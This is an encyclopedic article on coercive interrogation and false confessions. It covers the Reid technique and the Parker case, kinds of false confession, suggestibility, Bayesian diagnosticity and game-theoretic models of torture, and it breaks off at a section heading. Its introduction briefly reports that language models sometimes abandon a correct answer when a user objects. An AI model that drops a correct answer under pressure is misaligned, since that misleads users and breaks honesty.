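# Coercive interrogation, false confessions and information extracted under pressure

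## How pressure is applied in interrogation, and the kinds of false confession

Coercive interrogation is questioning that uses force, threats, deception or exhaustion to make a person admit or disclose something. It sometimes gets the truth, but a person under pressure has a reason to say whatever will end it, so it also produces false confessions, in which innocent people admit to crimes, and other false information. Psychologists, lawyers and criminologists have studied the causes using court files, laboratory experiments, recorded interviews and archival records of torture. AI researchers now run related tests on language models, which sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it.

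Much of modern American police interrogation goes back to John Reid and a murder in Lincoln, Nebraska. On 14 December 1955 Darrel Parker, the city's forester, came home for lunch and found his wife Nancy dead. Someone had raped and strangled her. After a week with few leads, the police called in Reid, a former Chicago policeman who specialised in the polygraph, or lie detector, which records signs of stress such as breathing and pulse while a person answers questions.

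The fullest record of what Reid did is *Parker v. Sigler* (1969), the ruling on the confession by the 8th Circuit, a federal appeals court. The prosecutor had asked Parker to help with the investigation without telling him that he was the prime suspect. Parker set out at about seven in the morning and travelled 225 miles, and Reid began questioning him at 11.45. They sat alone in a small windowless room with their knees touching. Reid admitted that he had stroked Parker's hair and lifted his chin to make him keep eye contact. He accused Parker of the murder several times and told him that the lie detector had shown he was lying. After a break, Reid began again at 6.30 in the evening, when Parker got a sandwich and some milk, his first food in twelve hours. Parker admitted nothing until eight o'clock, and he signed a confession at about midnight.

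Parker took back his confession the next day, but a jury convicted him and he was sentenced to life in prison. The prosecution later conceded that the record would not have supported a conviction without the confession. The appeals court held in 1969 that Reid had coerced the confession. The US Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 1970 on the procedural ground that Nebraska should first have had a chance to decide the question properly, and Parker left prison on parole the same year. In 1978 another man, Wesley Peery, told his own lawyers that he was the killer. Police had questioned Peery in 1955, and he had passed his polygraph test. The Los Angeles Times' *Confession in 1955 Murder Case* (1988) reported that his lawyers had sworn to keep the secret until he died. Nebraska pardoned Parker in 1991 and formally declared him innocent in 2012, when he was 80, with an apology and $500,000,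 according to the Innocence Project's *Wrongfully Convicted Nebraska Man Is Compensated after 57 Years* (2012).

By then Reid's method had spread across the country. The Flatwater Free Press' *A famed police interrogation technique led to infamous false confessions in Nebraska* traces his fame to the Parker case and reports that police agencies in the state still defend the technique as one tool among several.

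### From the third degree to psychology

In an investigative interview, the questioner seeks a full and accurate account and does not presume guilt. In an interrogation, the questioner presumes that the person is guilty or is withholding something, and seeks an admission or disclosure. Police officers often move from one to the other within an afternoon, and the person being questioned may not notice.

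From the nineteenth century into the 1930s, American police routinely used violent interrogation methods they called the "third degree". In 1931 the Wickersham Commission, a federal inquiry into law enforcement, described threats, long isolation, the withholding of food and sleep, and beatings with rubber hoses and other instruments that seldom left marks. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a 2025 research review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, dates the steep decline of these methods to between the 1930s and the 1960s. The Supreme Court contributed to the decline in 1936 with *Brown v. Mississippi*, which overturned convictions based on confessions obtained by beating. The practice did not end completely, and there are documented cases in Chicago from as late as 1991.

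Psychological methods took its place. Fred Inbau, a lawyer and criminologist in Chicago, published an influential manual in 1942, and Reid later joined him as co-author. Their *Criminal Interrogation and Confessions* first appeared in 1962 and reached its fifth edition in 2013. Hundreds of thousands of investigators have trained in the Reid technique, the best-known accusatorial method. The interrogator asserts guilt, rejects denials and steers the suspect towards confessing. Other countries adopted different methods, notably Britain, with the information-gathering PEACE model.

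### The Reid technique, step by step

After reviewing the facts of the case, the investigator holds a non-accusatory Behavior Analysis Interview. The investigator asks ordinary questions about the suspect's movements, along with 15 to 20 "behavior-provoking" questions that truthful and deceptive people supposedly answer differently. *The Essential Elements of The Reid Technique*, a fact sheet from John E. Reid and Associates, gives an example from a day-care centre. When asked what should happen to a colleague who abused a child, one employee says the colleague should lose his job and face prosecution, while another says it depends on how often the abuse happened. The investigator also watches posture, gaze and tone of voice.

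If the investigator concludes that the suspect is probably guilty, the interrogation begins. It has nine steps.

1. The investigator tells the suspect outright that the investigation shows he did it, and may present evidence.
2. In a long monologue the investigator develops a "theme", a reason that excuses the act morally. The victim provoked it, or the employer paid so badly that anyone would have stolen.
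3. When the suspect tries to deny the accusation, the investigator cuts him off, so that denials become rarer.
4. The suspect then tends to offer reasons why he could not or would not have done it. The investigator turns these back into arguments for admitting it.
5. As the suspect starts to withdraw, the investigator works to hold his attention with a show of sincerity.
6. The suspect goes quiet and listens. The investigator narrows the theme towards a choice of explanations, and takes tears as a sign of guilt.
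7. The investigator asks the "alternative question", which offers a repellent version of the crime and a forgivable one: "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?"
8. Once the suspect has picked a version, the investigator has him repeat the admission before a witness and draws out details.
9. The investigator turns the spoken account into a written or recorded confession.

Both answers offered in the alternative question are admissions. A suspect can still insist that he did nothing, but he has to reject both answers to do so, after an hour or more in which every denial has failed.

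Researchers call these kinds of pressure maximization, minimization and false-evidence ploys. In maximization, the interrogator stresses the certainty of guilt and the seriousness of the consequences, so that denying seems useless or likely to make things worse. This pressure is heaviest in the opening confrontation and when the interrogator blocks denials. In minimization, the interrogator offers sympathy, excuses or a milder version of the act, so that confessing seems to have few consequences. It begins with the theme and is strongest in the alternative question. In a false-evidence ploy, the interrogator claims to have incriminating evidence that does not exist, such as a fingerprint or an eyewitness, usually to break down a suspect who keeps denying.

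Parker's testimony, as summarised by the Los Angeles Times, describes all three in rough form. Reid warned Parker that he would "fry" if he did not produce his wife's missing watch. Reid also suggested that Parker's wife had refused him sex and was probably seeing another man, which supplied a motive and a partial excuse. Kassin and colleagues count Reid's announcement that Parker had failed the polygraph as a false-evidence ploy.

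The eighth step matters because details make a confession convincing. The head of detectives in Lincoln counted 13 things in Parker's statement that, he said, only the killer could have known. Parker's lawyer answered that Reid had learned them from the investigators and fed them to Parker until he repeated them. Passing crime details from questioner to suspect is called contamination, and it makes a false confession appear to contain inside knowledge. Parker had also found the body, so he could have known some of the details without being told. The confession gave the wrong birthplaces for him and his parents, which the 8th Circuit listed among its reasons for holding it involuntary.

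### What the company teaches, and what its critics describe

John E. Reid and Associates rejects most of this account, and its written rules are stricter than its reputation suggests. They say investigators should begin with open questions, let the subject do about 80 per cent of the talking, withhold details of the crime and record everything. Investigators should not promise leniency or threaten "inevitable consequences", and they should reconsider if the suspect is still denying involvement after three or four hours. If the suspect confesses, they should do further checks. The company claims that the US government's description of science-based interrogation, which includes rapport, productive questions and strategic withholding of evidence, describes the Reid process. The comparison is fair for the interview but hard to extend to the interrogation, which the same fact sheet describes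 as an accusation followed by a monologue.

John E. Reid and Associates is more ambivalent about false evidence. Its general policy is to avoid lying about evidence that would settle the case. The company's *Clarifying Misrepresentations About Law Enforcement Interrogation Techniques* (2023) quotes the manual's advice to use fictitious evidence only as a "last resort", and never on a suspect who thinks he may have committed the crime but cannot remember it, or who is mentally impaired or young and socially immature.

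Three disagreements with the critics matter more than the rest.

The initial judgement of guilt is disputed. According to Kassin and colleagues, untrained people distinguish truth from lies about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and training and experience bring no significant improvement. Studies of the Reid technique's behavior-provoking questions found that the answers did not predict guilt. The company that teaches the technique replies, with some justification, that most of this research used students with nothing at stake, and interviewers who asked few or no follow-up questions. It cites a 2014 study as better evidence. In that study, an interrogator using the Reid technique correctly judged whether each of 33 participants had cheated, and federal agents were right about 87 of 89. But those participants were also research subjects rather than criminal suspects, and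 the researchers credited active questioning over passive observation of behaviour. The result therefore supports asking better questions, but gives little support for judging guilt from posture.

The second tactic is minimization, or playing down the seriousness of an act. Both sides would forbid an explicit promise of leniency. The company allows an investigator to minimize an act's moral seriousness or psychological consequences, but not its legal consequences. Its critics doubt that suspects can hear the first kind of minimization without inferring the second. If a detective keeps saying that anyone would have done the same, the suspect may reasonably conclude that the punishment will be light. Inbau and his co-authors called this "wishful thinking", but Kassin and colleagues point out that neutral readers of interrogation transcripts, who have no stake in the case, draw the same inference.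 The company dismisses that work as students guessing at sentences, and notes that courts look for an actual bargain. Courts do, but a frightened suspect may hear a promise where a court would not, and only his own understanding affects whether he confesses.

The manual's 1986 edition, as the company quotes it, says an innocent person "will remain steadfast in denying guilt" whatever the interrogator says, and advises easing off when a suspect seems innocent. Parker denied the murder for hours and then confessed to the man who devised the method. In 1988 Inbau, a co-author of that edition, was still calling talk of a forced confession "a lot of nonsense". Rules drawn from interrogators' experience are unreliable here because an interrogator who assumes that everyone who confesses is guilty will never recognize a false confession, so his experience will keep seeming to confirm that innocent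 people don't confess.

The company accepts that false confessions happen and attributes nearly all of them to investigators who broke the rules. It cites a review of early DNA exonerations by J. P. Blair, who found no false confession by a "cognitively normal" person without some coercive tactic such as force, explicit threats or promises, denial of sleep, or extremely long questioning. But the review doesn't show that the technique is safe when investigators follow the rules. When an interrogator has lied about evidence, offered excuses and questioned a suspect for fifteen hours, the case file can't show how much each contributed to the confession. Researchers run experiments mainly because they can vary one tactic at a time.

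### Voluntary, compliant and internalized confessions

In 1985 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman divided false confessions into three kinds, and most researchers still use their scheme or a revision of it.

A voluntary false confession is one made without any pressure from police. About 200 people claimed to have kidnapped the aviator Charles Lindbergh's infant son in 1932. People make such confessions for notoriety, out of a need for punishment, or because they cannot tell fantasy from fact, but the most common motive may be to protect someone. In one survey that Kassin and colleagues cite, 17 per cent of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they did it to protect someone else.

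A compliant false confession comes from someone who knows he is innocent but confesses to escape the pressure or gain some benefit. The benefit can be very small compared with a prison sentence: sleep, a phone call, permission to go home, the next dose of a drug. People generally give too much weight to immediate consequences and too little to distant ones, and isolation and fatigue make this worse. Innocence can add to the problem, because an innocent person may expect the mistake to be corrected. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison before DNA cleared him of rape and murder, later explained that he had told the police "what they wanted to hear" and had trusted that it would all be put right. Parker's confession was probably compliant too, since he recanted within a day, but the appeals court had to decide only whether he had confessed voluntarily, not what he believed when he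 signed.

In an internalized false confession, an innocent person comes to believe, at least for a time, that he committed the crime. This is the hardest kind to believe, and the usual example is the case of Peter Reilly, who was 18 when he found his mother beaten to death in 1973. Police questioned him for hours and told him that he had failed a polygraph test and that the polygraph was infallible. Kassin and colleagues reproduce his statements, which changed in stages. At first he remembered nothing of a killing but said, "This test is giving me doubts right now." Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He seems to have inferred his guilt from what police told him, since he still had no memory of the crime. Later he developed one and described slashing his mother's throat with a razor. A court convicted him, and he was exonerated soon after his release.

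Gisli Gudjonsson, a psychologist and former detective, and his colleague James MacKeith had proposed in 1982 that such suspects develop a deep distrust of their own memory and begin to rely on what other people tell them. The Reid manual's ban on using fictitious evidence against suspects who think they "may have" done it seems meant to protect people like Reilly. But it would not have covered him when the police told him about the test, because he only began to doubt himself after that.

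In 1997, the social scientists Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo proposed calling these "persuaded" false confessions, because the belief is often shallow and brief. Michael Crowe, aged 14, whose sister had been stabbed to death in her bed, told detectives after they had interrogated him repeatedly and presented false evidence, "I'm not sure how I did it. All I know is I did it." He had concluded that he was guilty, but seems to have formed almost no memory of the killing. The term "persuaded" fits his case well, but it fits less well in Iceland, where five suspects in two presumed murders in the 1970s held on to their false beliefs for between a month and several years, or in the Nebraska case of the "Beatrice Six", where two defendants still had vivid memories of the killing after DNA had cleared them. The strength and duration of such beliefs seem to vary, and the older term covers the whole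 range.

### Who is most at risk

Most people under interrogation do not confess falsely, so researchers have tried to measure what makes some suspects give in. The standard instruments are the two Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scales, which date from the 1980s. The tester reads out a short story and then asks questions about it, many of them misleading. "Yield" is the number of misleading questions the person gives in to. The tester then says firmly that there were mistakes and repeats the questions. "Shift" is the number of answers that change. Yield depends mostly on cognitive abilities such as memory, while shift is more closely related to anxiety and low self-esteem. A person with a good memory can therefore still abandon a correct answer when someone in authority criticizes it. Shift also rises with compliance, the readiness to go along with a request for some gain, which Gudjonsson measures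 with a separate questionnaire.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Henry Otgaar and colleagues, summarised by Kassin and colleagues, found that suggestibility and compliance scores were more strongly linked to false confessions in field studies than in experiments. In field studies, people who said they had confessed falsely or who disputed their confession scored more than one standard deviation higher on both measures. In experiments, the difference was only a third of a standard deviation for suggestibility and was not significant for compliance. Both kinds of study have limitations, because field researchers often cannot be sure that a confession was false, and experimenters cannot apply anything like the pressure of a murder inquiry.

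People with intellectual disabilities often have trouble understanding their rights, following the questions and foreseeing the consequences of an admission. The Flatwater Free Press, citing the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database, reports that 72 per cent of exonerees with mental impairments had falsely confessed, compared with 9 per cent of those without. These figures cover only people who were wrongly convicted, so they do not show how likely any one suspect is to confess falsely. Autism and attention-deficit disorder can cause other difficulties, including impulsive answers and vague answers that an officer may mistake for evasion.

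Mental illness is also over-represented among false confessors, although diagnoses made years after a conviction should be treated with caution. David MacKenzie, a British prisoner, confessed to killing two elderly women and then to several other crimes he could not have committed, including a murder someone had invented to test him. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions. People with a history of abuse or other trauma also tend to be more suggestible.

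In the same registry, more than a third of exonerated minors had falsely confessed, as had more than three-quarters of those under 14. By 15 or 16, most adolescents reason about as well as adults on simple tasks in calm conditions, but under stress they do worse and give more weight to immediate rewards, such as going home. John E. Reid and Associates agrees that juveniles and mentally impaired people are more susceptible, and its guidance rules out active persuasion for children under ten. For those aged 10 to 15, as Michael Crowe was, it permits a confrontational approach, with the amount of persuasion depending on the investigator's judgment of the child's maturity.

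## Why an answer given under pressure may say little about the truth

Some suspects hold out and others give in, and anyone who reads a confession afterwards seldom knows which kind of suspect made it. The confession is good evidence only if guilty people confess under that method of questioning much more often than innocent people do. Researchers call this comparison diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P(confess | guilty) ÷ P(confess | innocent)

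The first term is the probability that a guilty person confesses, and the second is the probability that an innocent person does. If they are equal, the ratio is 1 and a confession is worthless as evidence. Otherwise a form of Bayes' theorem gives its weight:

odds of guilt after the confession = odds of guilt before it × diagnosticity

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance of guilt means odds of 1 to 4. The table uses invented numbers to compare two methods of interrogation.

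| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people who confess | 50% | 90% |
| Innocent people who confess | 5% | 40% |
| Diagnosticity | 10 | 2.25 |
| Chance of guilt after a confession, if it was 50% before | 91% | 69% |
| Chance of guilt after a confession, if it was 20% before | 71% | 36% |

Suppose police question 1,000 suspects, of whom 200 are guilty. Method A produces 140 confessions, 40 of them false. Method B produces 500, 320 of them false. A police chief who judged the methods only by the number of confessions would choose method B, although most of those who confessed would be innocent.

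Method B does make denials more reliable. Only 4 per cent of the people who still deny the crime under it are guilty, compared with 12 per cent under method A. An interrogator could therefore use it to clear suspects if he were willing to believe them, but an accusatorial interrogator treats their denials as resistance to overcome.

The starting probability of guilt matters as much as the method. In *Tortured Logic* (2017), the political scientist John Schiemann cites an estimate by the torture scholar Darius Rejali that the French arrested at least 15 innocent people for every insurgent during the Battle of Algiers. At those odds, a person who confessed under method A would have a 40 per cent chance of being guilty, and one who confessed under method B only 13 per cent. Nobody knows how often guilty and innocent people confess in real interrogations. Kassin and colleagues point out that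 exoneration databases miss people whom police clear before trial and people who plead guilty to a lesser charge. This is one reason researchers measure both rates in laboratories.

### Relief now, punishment later

A simple decision model shows why an innocent person might confess at all. Let R be the value of immediate relief, such as sleep or an end to the shouting. Let C be the cost of punishment, and p the extra risk of punishment that the suspect thinks a confession would bring. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to the future. He confesses when

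R > δ × p × C

Suppose a suspect values relief from the interrogation at 10 and rates the harm of prison at 1,000. If he gives the future its full weight and thinks confessing raises his risk of prison by 50 percentage points, the expected harm is 500, far more than the relief is worth to him, so he refuses. If exhaustion cuts the weight he gives the future to a tenth and he thinks confessing adds only 5 points to the risk, the expected harm counts for only 5 in his decision, and he confesses.

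If an innocent suspect trusts, as Jeffrey Deskovic did, that the mistake will be corrected, he underestimates p. A guilty suspect has less reason to hope that the evidence will clear him. Among the interrogator's tactics, isolation and long hours raise R, minimization makes C look smaller, and a false-evidence ploy lowers p, because a suspect who thinks a court will convict him anyway has little to lose by confessing.

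In *Temporal discounting*, Stephanie Madon of Iowa State University and her colleagues tested the short-sightedness in this model on students. In an interview about criminal and unethical acts, 81 participants changed how often they admitted to such behaviour to avoid an immediate consequence, even though this raised their risk of a later one. A second experiment with 143 participants gave the same result. Yang (2012), in *How uncertain future consequences exacerbate a propensity among suspects*, questioned 209 people about 20 such acts and found more short-sighted decisions when the later consequences were uncertain. Conviction would seem similarly uncertain to an innocent person who expects someone to discover the mistake. But these participants were answering questions about their own pasts, so the experiments show how admissions respond to incentives, not how often people confess falsely.

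Torture raises R without any obvious limit. As the pain grows, almost everyone, guilty or innocent, comes to value relief more than avoiding any later punishment. Both confession rates then approach 100 per cent and diagnosticity falls towards 1. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria likewise argued that severe pain forces the sufferer to take the shortest way out, so that torture will "most effectually destroy all difference" between the innocent and the guilty.

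Beccaria thought that at lower levels of pain, torture sorts people by their strength, so that "the robust will escape, and the feeble be condemned." He suggested that a mathematician would be better suited than a judge to working out, from an innocent man's muscles and nerves, how much pain will make him confess to a given crime. In his day, a confession under torture was void unless the prisoner later confirmed it on oath, but this safeguard did little to help because the judge could torture him again if he refused. Some countries allowed this only three times, and others let the judge decide how many times. Beccaria added that an innocent man could only lose by the procedure, since he suffered even if he was acquitted, while a guilty man who held out suffered torture instead of a heavier penalty.

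The objection that people under torture will say whatever the torturer wants is much older than Beccaria. In *Torture*, David Friedman describes two Athenian court speeches, written by the same orator, about the testimony of tortured slaves. One claims that such testimony is worthless for this reason, and the other that it has never proved false.

Even if torture sorts people by strength, as Beccaria argued, confessions would be completely worthless only if guilty and innocent people resisted equally well and the questioner wanted nothing more than an admission. Guilty people usually know things that innocent people do not, and a questioner can ask about them.

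### Checkable and uncheckable answers

If a suspect says where he buried a weapon, the police can dig there. An innocent person would almost never guess the right place, so a correct answer is strong evidence even if the pressure was so great that everyone named a place. The police can't check a motive this way. If an interrogator asks about the purpose of a meeting or the details of a plot, a false answer that fits his suspicions may bring the suspect the same relief from the pressure as a true one, and the interrogator may have no quick way to tell them apart.

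Even a checkable detail proves little if the suspect could have learned it from the police. Darrel Parker's lawyer said this was how Parker knew the 13 details in his confession. Schiemann similarly distinguishes objective questions from leading ones. An innocent detainee can't answer "what is the address of the safe house?", but he can say yes to "the safe house is at 10 Maple Lane, isn't it?" That yes adds no new information, because the interrogator supplied the address.

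In a published comment on Schiemann's article, Hans Draminsky Petersen, a doctor and former vice-chair of the UN's torture-prevention subcommittee, objected that innocent people can also answer open questions, by naming real people who had nothing to do with the crime. The objection is serious because checking a name takes far longer than searching a house. The police may have to arrest the named person, who can then escape the same treatment by naming somebody else. Beccaria had already asked whether a man who accuses himself will not "yet more readily accuse others".

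A detainee who knows an address can prove it by giving the address, but one who knows nothing can't prove his ignorance, because a determined liar would also say "I don't know." Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer, wrote in another comment on the article that his superiors took a detainee's failure to answer as proof that he was withholding something. Treating silence as evidence of knowledge leaves an ignorant detainee no way to show that he is ignorant, and it violates the rule for odds. If a correct answer raises the probability that a detainee has information, his silence must lower it, at least slightly.

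### The commitment problem

In *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (2016), the Northwestern University economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely set these difficulties aside and modelled an interrogator with an easier task. He can check every answer, wants only information, and has only torture to get it with. The suspect either has true information, such as several addresses, or knows nothing. The interrogator knows only the probability that the suspect is informed. In each round the interrogator demands some information and tortures the suspect if he does not get it. Torture also has a downside for the interrogator, which may be moral disgust, the risk of prosecution, or the use of a cell and staff that he needs for somebody else.

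In an invented example of the model, an interrogator holds 100 suspects, 80 of them informed, and can torture each one for up to two rounds. Each round is a loss of one unit to the suspect and one to the interrogator, and information is measured in the same units. If the interrogator could commit in advance to torturing every silent suspect twice, and to demanding no more than two units of information from anyone, all 80 informed suspects would give him two units each, or 160 in total. He would torture only the 20 who know nothing, losing 40 units and leaving a net gain of 120.

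In practice the interrogator can reconsider after the first round. If all 80 informed suspects had talked, he would know that the remaining 20 were ignorant, and he would stop. But then an informed suspect could have escaped the second round by staying silent through the first, so not all of them would have talked. A second round is worthwhile for the interrogator only if at least half of the silent suspects are informed. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, 60 informed suspects start talking in the first round and 20 stay silent, along with the 20 who know nothing.

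The 60 give two units each over the two rounds, and torturing the other 40 in the first round subtracts 40 units. In the second round the 20 holdouts give one unit each, which exactly offsets the loss from torturing the ignorant. The net gain is 80, a third less than before, and the interrogator has tortured informed people as well as ignorant ones. Adding a third round would lower the total.

Marginal Revolution's *Jeff Ely on torture and commitment* (2010) includes Ely's shorter version of the problem. If torture brought quick concessions, the interrogator would soon stop torturing anyone who stayed silent, and then nobody would concede.

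Baliga and Ely derive a general ceiling on the number of rounds. Write μ for the starting probability that the suspect is informed, c for the interrogator's cost per round and Δ for the suspect's. The number of rounds cannot exceed the largest k for which

(1 − μ) × [c/(Δ + c) + c/(2Δ + c) + … + c/(kΔ + c)] ≤ μ

If the suspect has an even chance of being informed and each round of torture is equally bad for him and the interrogator, the interrogator can credibly threaten at most two rounds. The value of the information does not appear in the formula, so higher stakes do not make a longer threat credible. The maximum number of rounds is the same whether the interrogator can change his mind every hour or every day, but hourly rounds add up to far less pain and therefore extract far less information. As the rounds become very short, the value of torture falls to zero.

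This result depends heavily on how bad torturing is for the interrogator. If it is a tenth as bad for him as being tortured is for the suspect, the formula allows more than 14,000 rounds, or about 20 months with a decision every hour. A government whose officials feel little disgust and fear no prosecution could keep up its threats for a long time. The model is therefore a better argument against reluctant torture by a law-abiding state, which is what most defenders of torture propose, than against torture by a dictatorship.

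The interrogator also has trouble making a believable promise to stop. Once a suspect gives up one address, he has shown that he is informed and may know others, which gives the interrogator a reason to demand more. Baliga and Ely call this a ratchet effect. Without a fixed deadline, their model always has an equilibrium in which this effect keeps the suspect from ever talking, and the interrogator, expecting silence, does not torture him. They quote an al-Qaeda training manual that warns recruits that giving a little information will bring more torture and tells them to stay silent.

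Defenders of torture usually appeal to a ticking bomb, where the attack will come at a known time. The deadline can help the interrogator, because a suspect who talks near the end knows there is little time left to extract more. But the interrogator has to wait until late, and can get only as much as the remaining time allows. If the secret is a single code that is useless unless complete, and the suspect would rather endure one round of torture than reveal it, he will refuse in the last round. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the interrogator gets nothing.

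The obvious solutions create new problems. Having a harsher method available can make a milder one less effective, because a suspect who might have talked under sleep deprivation expects to be waterboarded once he shows that he knows something. A sadist's threats are credible because he would willingly go on torturing suspects who know nothing. But he can't be trusted to stop, and his employer can dismiss him as soon as a suspect stays silent. Small payments for each piece of information work in the model, provided the law forbids torture. The interrogator then pays only for what he gets, and a suspect who talks does not risk anything worse. Baliga and Ely leave aside the objection that payments would reward crime.

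### Schiemann's eight outcomes

Schiemann's interrogator, unlike Baliga and Ely's, may not recognise a true answer, and he can't tell whether a detainee who has talked is still hiding something. The detainee may be cooperative (he knows something and will talk if he believes this will stop the torture), resistant (he will never give up anything valuable) or innocent. The interrogator is pragmatic and would rather not use torture, but the detainee can't rule out that the interrogator is a sadist. The detainee decides what to say, and the interrogator then decides whether to torture him.

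Schiemann finds eight possible outcomes, depending on how far the detainee trusts the interrogator to stop, whether the interrogator thinks the detainee has told everything, and how likely the interrogator thinks it is that a silent detainee is innocent. In four of them, a cooperative detainee gives all or part of his valuable information, and the interrogator either stops or tortures him anyway. In two more, the detainee answers a leading question with the yes the interrogator wanted, and the interrogator either can't tell whether it is true or knows it is false and accepts it. In the remaining two, the detainee reveals nothing, and the interrogator either tortures him or decides that he is probably innocent.

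The detainee tells everything in only two of the eight outcomes, and Schiemann concludes from this that torture is unreliable. The count alone is weak support, because nothing in the model makes the outcomes equally common. He also compares how much of the range of possible beliefs each outcome covers, but this measures likelihood only if every combination of beliefs is equally likely. His earlier article, *Interrogational Torture* (2012), uses the economist Roger Koppl's definition of reliability as the share of true judgements among all judgements. Calculating that share requires knowing how often each outcome happens.

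Schiemann argues that a cooperative detainee talks only if he believes that silence will bring torture, and that the threat is credible only if the interrogator tortures people who stay silent. Because the interrogator can't tell which of them are innocent, he has to be willing to torture innocent people too. Baliga and Ely's model has the same consequence, and in their case of perfect commitment only the ignorant suffer. Schiemann also expects the torture to get worse over time, because an interrogator can't change what a detainee knows and can only increase the pain.

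Dustin Howes (2012), in *Torture Is Not a Game*, objects to modelling torture as strategic choice at all. He argues that torture attacks a person's capacity to choose, so such a model misdescribes it and could even lead officials to try to perfect torture. Petersen similarly writes that torturers aim at a breakdown in which the victim no longer knows what he is saying. Schiemann replies that he is testing the logic of torture's defenders, who assume that a victim weighs pain against silence. He adds that some survivors' memoirs describe this kind of calculation.

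His reply is fair but incomplete. An informed person who breaks down may blurt out the truth without considering whether the interrogator will keep his word, so the models may exaggerate how often informed people hold out. But an ignorant person who breaks down will also say something, and the interrogator still has to tell the two apart. Howes accepts that torture sometimes produces true information, but he thinks the historical evidence already shows that it does so too unreliably to be useful.

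### When coercion would yield the truth

According to antidismal's *The economics of torture (updated)* (2009), Koppl argued that torture extracts the truth only if the interrogator can recognise the truth when he hears it and can credibly promise to stop once he has heard it. In the models, the interrogator must also have good reason to think that the prisoner knows the answer, and the prisoner must believe that silence will bring more pain.

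A robber who wants the combination of a safe in front of him can come close to meeting all of these conditions. The owner almost certainly knows the number, and the robber can try it within seconds. Once the safe is open, the robber has little reason to stay. If the owner would rather lose the contents than suffer more pain, he will probably tell the truth.

An intelligence officer questioning a suspected member of a secret network is in a much worse position. He may have the wrong person. A search could take days, and many of his questions will be about plans and loyalties that no search can settle. Each true answer gives him a reason to ask for more, so his promise to stop is hard to believe. Official permission may also lead to torture in cases with little evidence, a "slippery slope" that Mialon, Mialon and Stinchcombe described in a model of security agencies' incentives. In those cases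 the suspect is less likely to be the right person, and an answer is worth less.

Police interrogators can usually make a believable promise to stop more easily, because a signed confession does end the questioning. But when the confession is a bare admission of guilt, with no details to check, a believable promise makes it weaker evidence of guilt, since an innocent suspect can rely on the promise as much as a guilty one.

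## Proven false confessions: what the case archives show

Several hundred people in the United States have confessed to crimes and later won official recognition that they were innocent. Researchers studying these cases must first be sure that the confession was false. In their 2004 study, *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*, law professor Drizin and criminologist Leo accepted only four kinds of proof.

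1. The crime never happened. Three people with intellectual disabilities went to prison in Alabama for killing Victoria Banks's newborn baby, until a medical examination showed that an earlier sterilisation had left her unable to have one.
2. The confessor could not physically have done it. In three Chicago cases, jail records showed that the defendant had been locked up at the time of the crime.
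3. Someone else turns out to be the culprit. Christopher Ochoa confessed to a rape and murder at a Pizza Hut in Austin, Texas, in 1988. He left prison in 2001, after another prisoner, Achim Marino, had led investigators to the weapon and his DNA had matched semen from the scene.
4. Scientific evidence clears the confessor. The charges against Michael Crowe collapsed when DNA tests identified his sister's blood on a drifter's sweatshirt.

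This standard leaves out many people who were probably innocent. After 24 hours in custody, Anthony Moody, also from Chicago, confessed to choking his girlfriend to death. Analysts later found light traces of his DNA in her body, and he said the two had slept together a few days earlier. The analysts also found much heavier traces from a man police were already holding for other rapes and murders. Drizin and Leo left Moody out because his DNA was present and nobody had charged the other man.

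### How many cases there are

Three archives collect exonerations, in which the authorities clear someone after a conviction. Kassin and colleagues give their figures as of 2024.

| Archive | What it counts | Share involving a false confession | Share in homicide cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence Project | US exonerations by DNA; the confession may be a co-defendant's | nearly 30% | 61% |
| National Registry of Exonerations | More than 3,600 US exonerations by any means since 1989; only the exoneree's own confession | 13% | 23% |
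| European Registry of Exonerations | 136 exonerations in 20 countries | 37% | up to 52% |

Differing definitions seem to explain much of the gap between the two American figures. Of the first 250 people cleared by DNA, 40 (16 per cent) had themselves confessed, which is close to the National Registry's share. The share is probably higher in homicides because a murder often leaves no eyewitness, so police depend more on getting a confession.

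These figures are shares of known wrongful convictions, not the chance that a given confession is false. The figures on race need the same caution. Black people make up 13.6 per cent of the US population but 53 per cent of the first 3,200 people in the National Registry, and Kassin and colleagues report a similar imbalance among false confessors. There is good evidence that police are more likely to suspect Black people, but hardly any research on whether innocent Black suspects are more likely to confess once an interrogation begins.

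### Long interrogations

Drizin and Leo collected 125 proven false confessions that American police obtained between 1971 and 2002, the largest such collection at the time. They found most of them by searching news and legal databases. In about two-thirds of the 125 cases, the confessor's innocence came to light before trial, usually through DNA.

The best-known finding is that these interrogations were long. In the 47 cases where Drizin and Leo could establish the length, the average was 16.3 hours. About a third lasted between 6 and 12 hours, and 39 per cent between 12 and 24. Observers in the United States and Britain have found that most ordinary interrogations last between half an hour and two hours, and 631 North American investigators put their own average at 1.6 hours.

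In their critical review *False Confessions* (2024), Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski object that the 16.3 hours include time when nobody was asking questions. This method counts six hours of waiting in a cell followed by one hour of questioning as a seven-hour interrogation. Kassin and colleagues acknowledge that the figure covers the whole period from start to finish, but regard isolation and lost sleep as pressures in themselves. Welner and colleagues reply that waiting is mostly dull, and cite a study of video recordings in which most young suspects sat quietly or slept during breaks. In the same recordings, two suspects wept, and another sobbed and hit his head against the wall.

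The comparison has a more serious problem. The 16.3 hours come mainly from the gravest crimes, where police have most reason to persist, while the average of an hour or two covers crimes of all kinds. A fair comparison would use interrogations that led to true confessions in equally serious cases. Drizin and Leo defend their choice of cases by saying that a researcher studying lung cancer would not take a random sample of healthy people, but that researcher would still need to know how many healthy people smoke to find out whether smoking causes the disease. Welner and colleagues cite one partial comparison, a 2011 study of offenders with mental illness, in which interrogations of six hours or more were as common among self-reported true confessions as among false ones. Long questioning is a good reason to examine a confession more closely, but the archives can't show how much it raises the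 risk.

### How innocent people came to know the details

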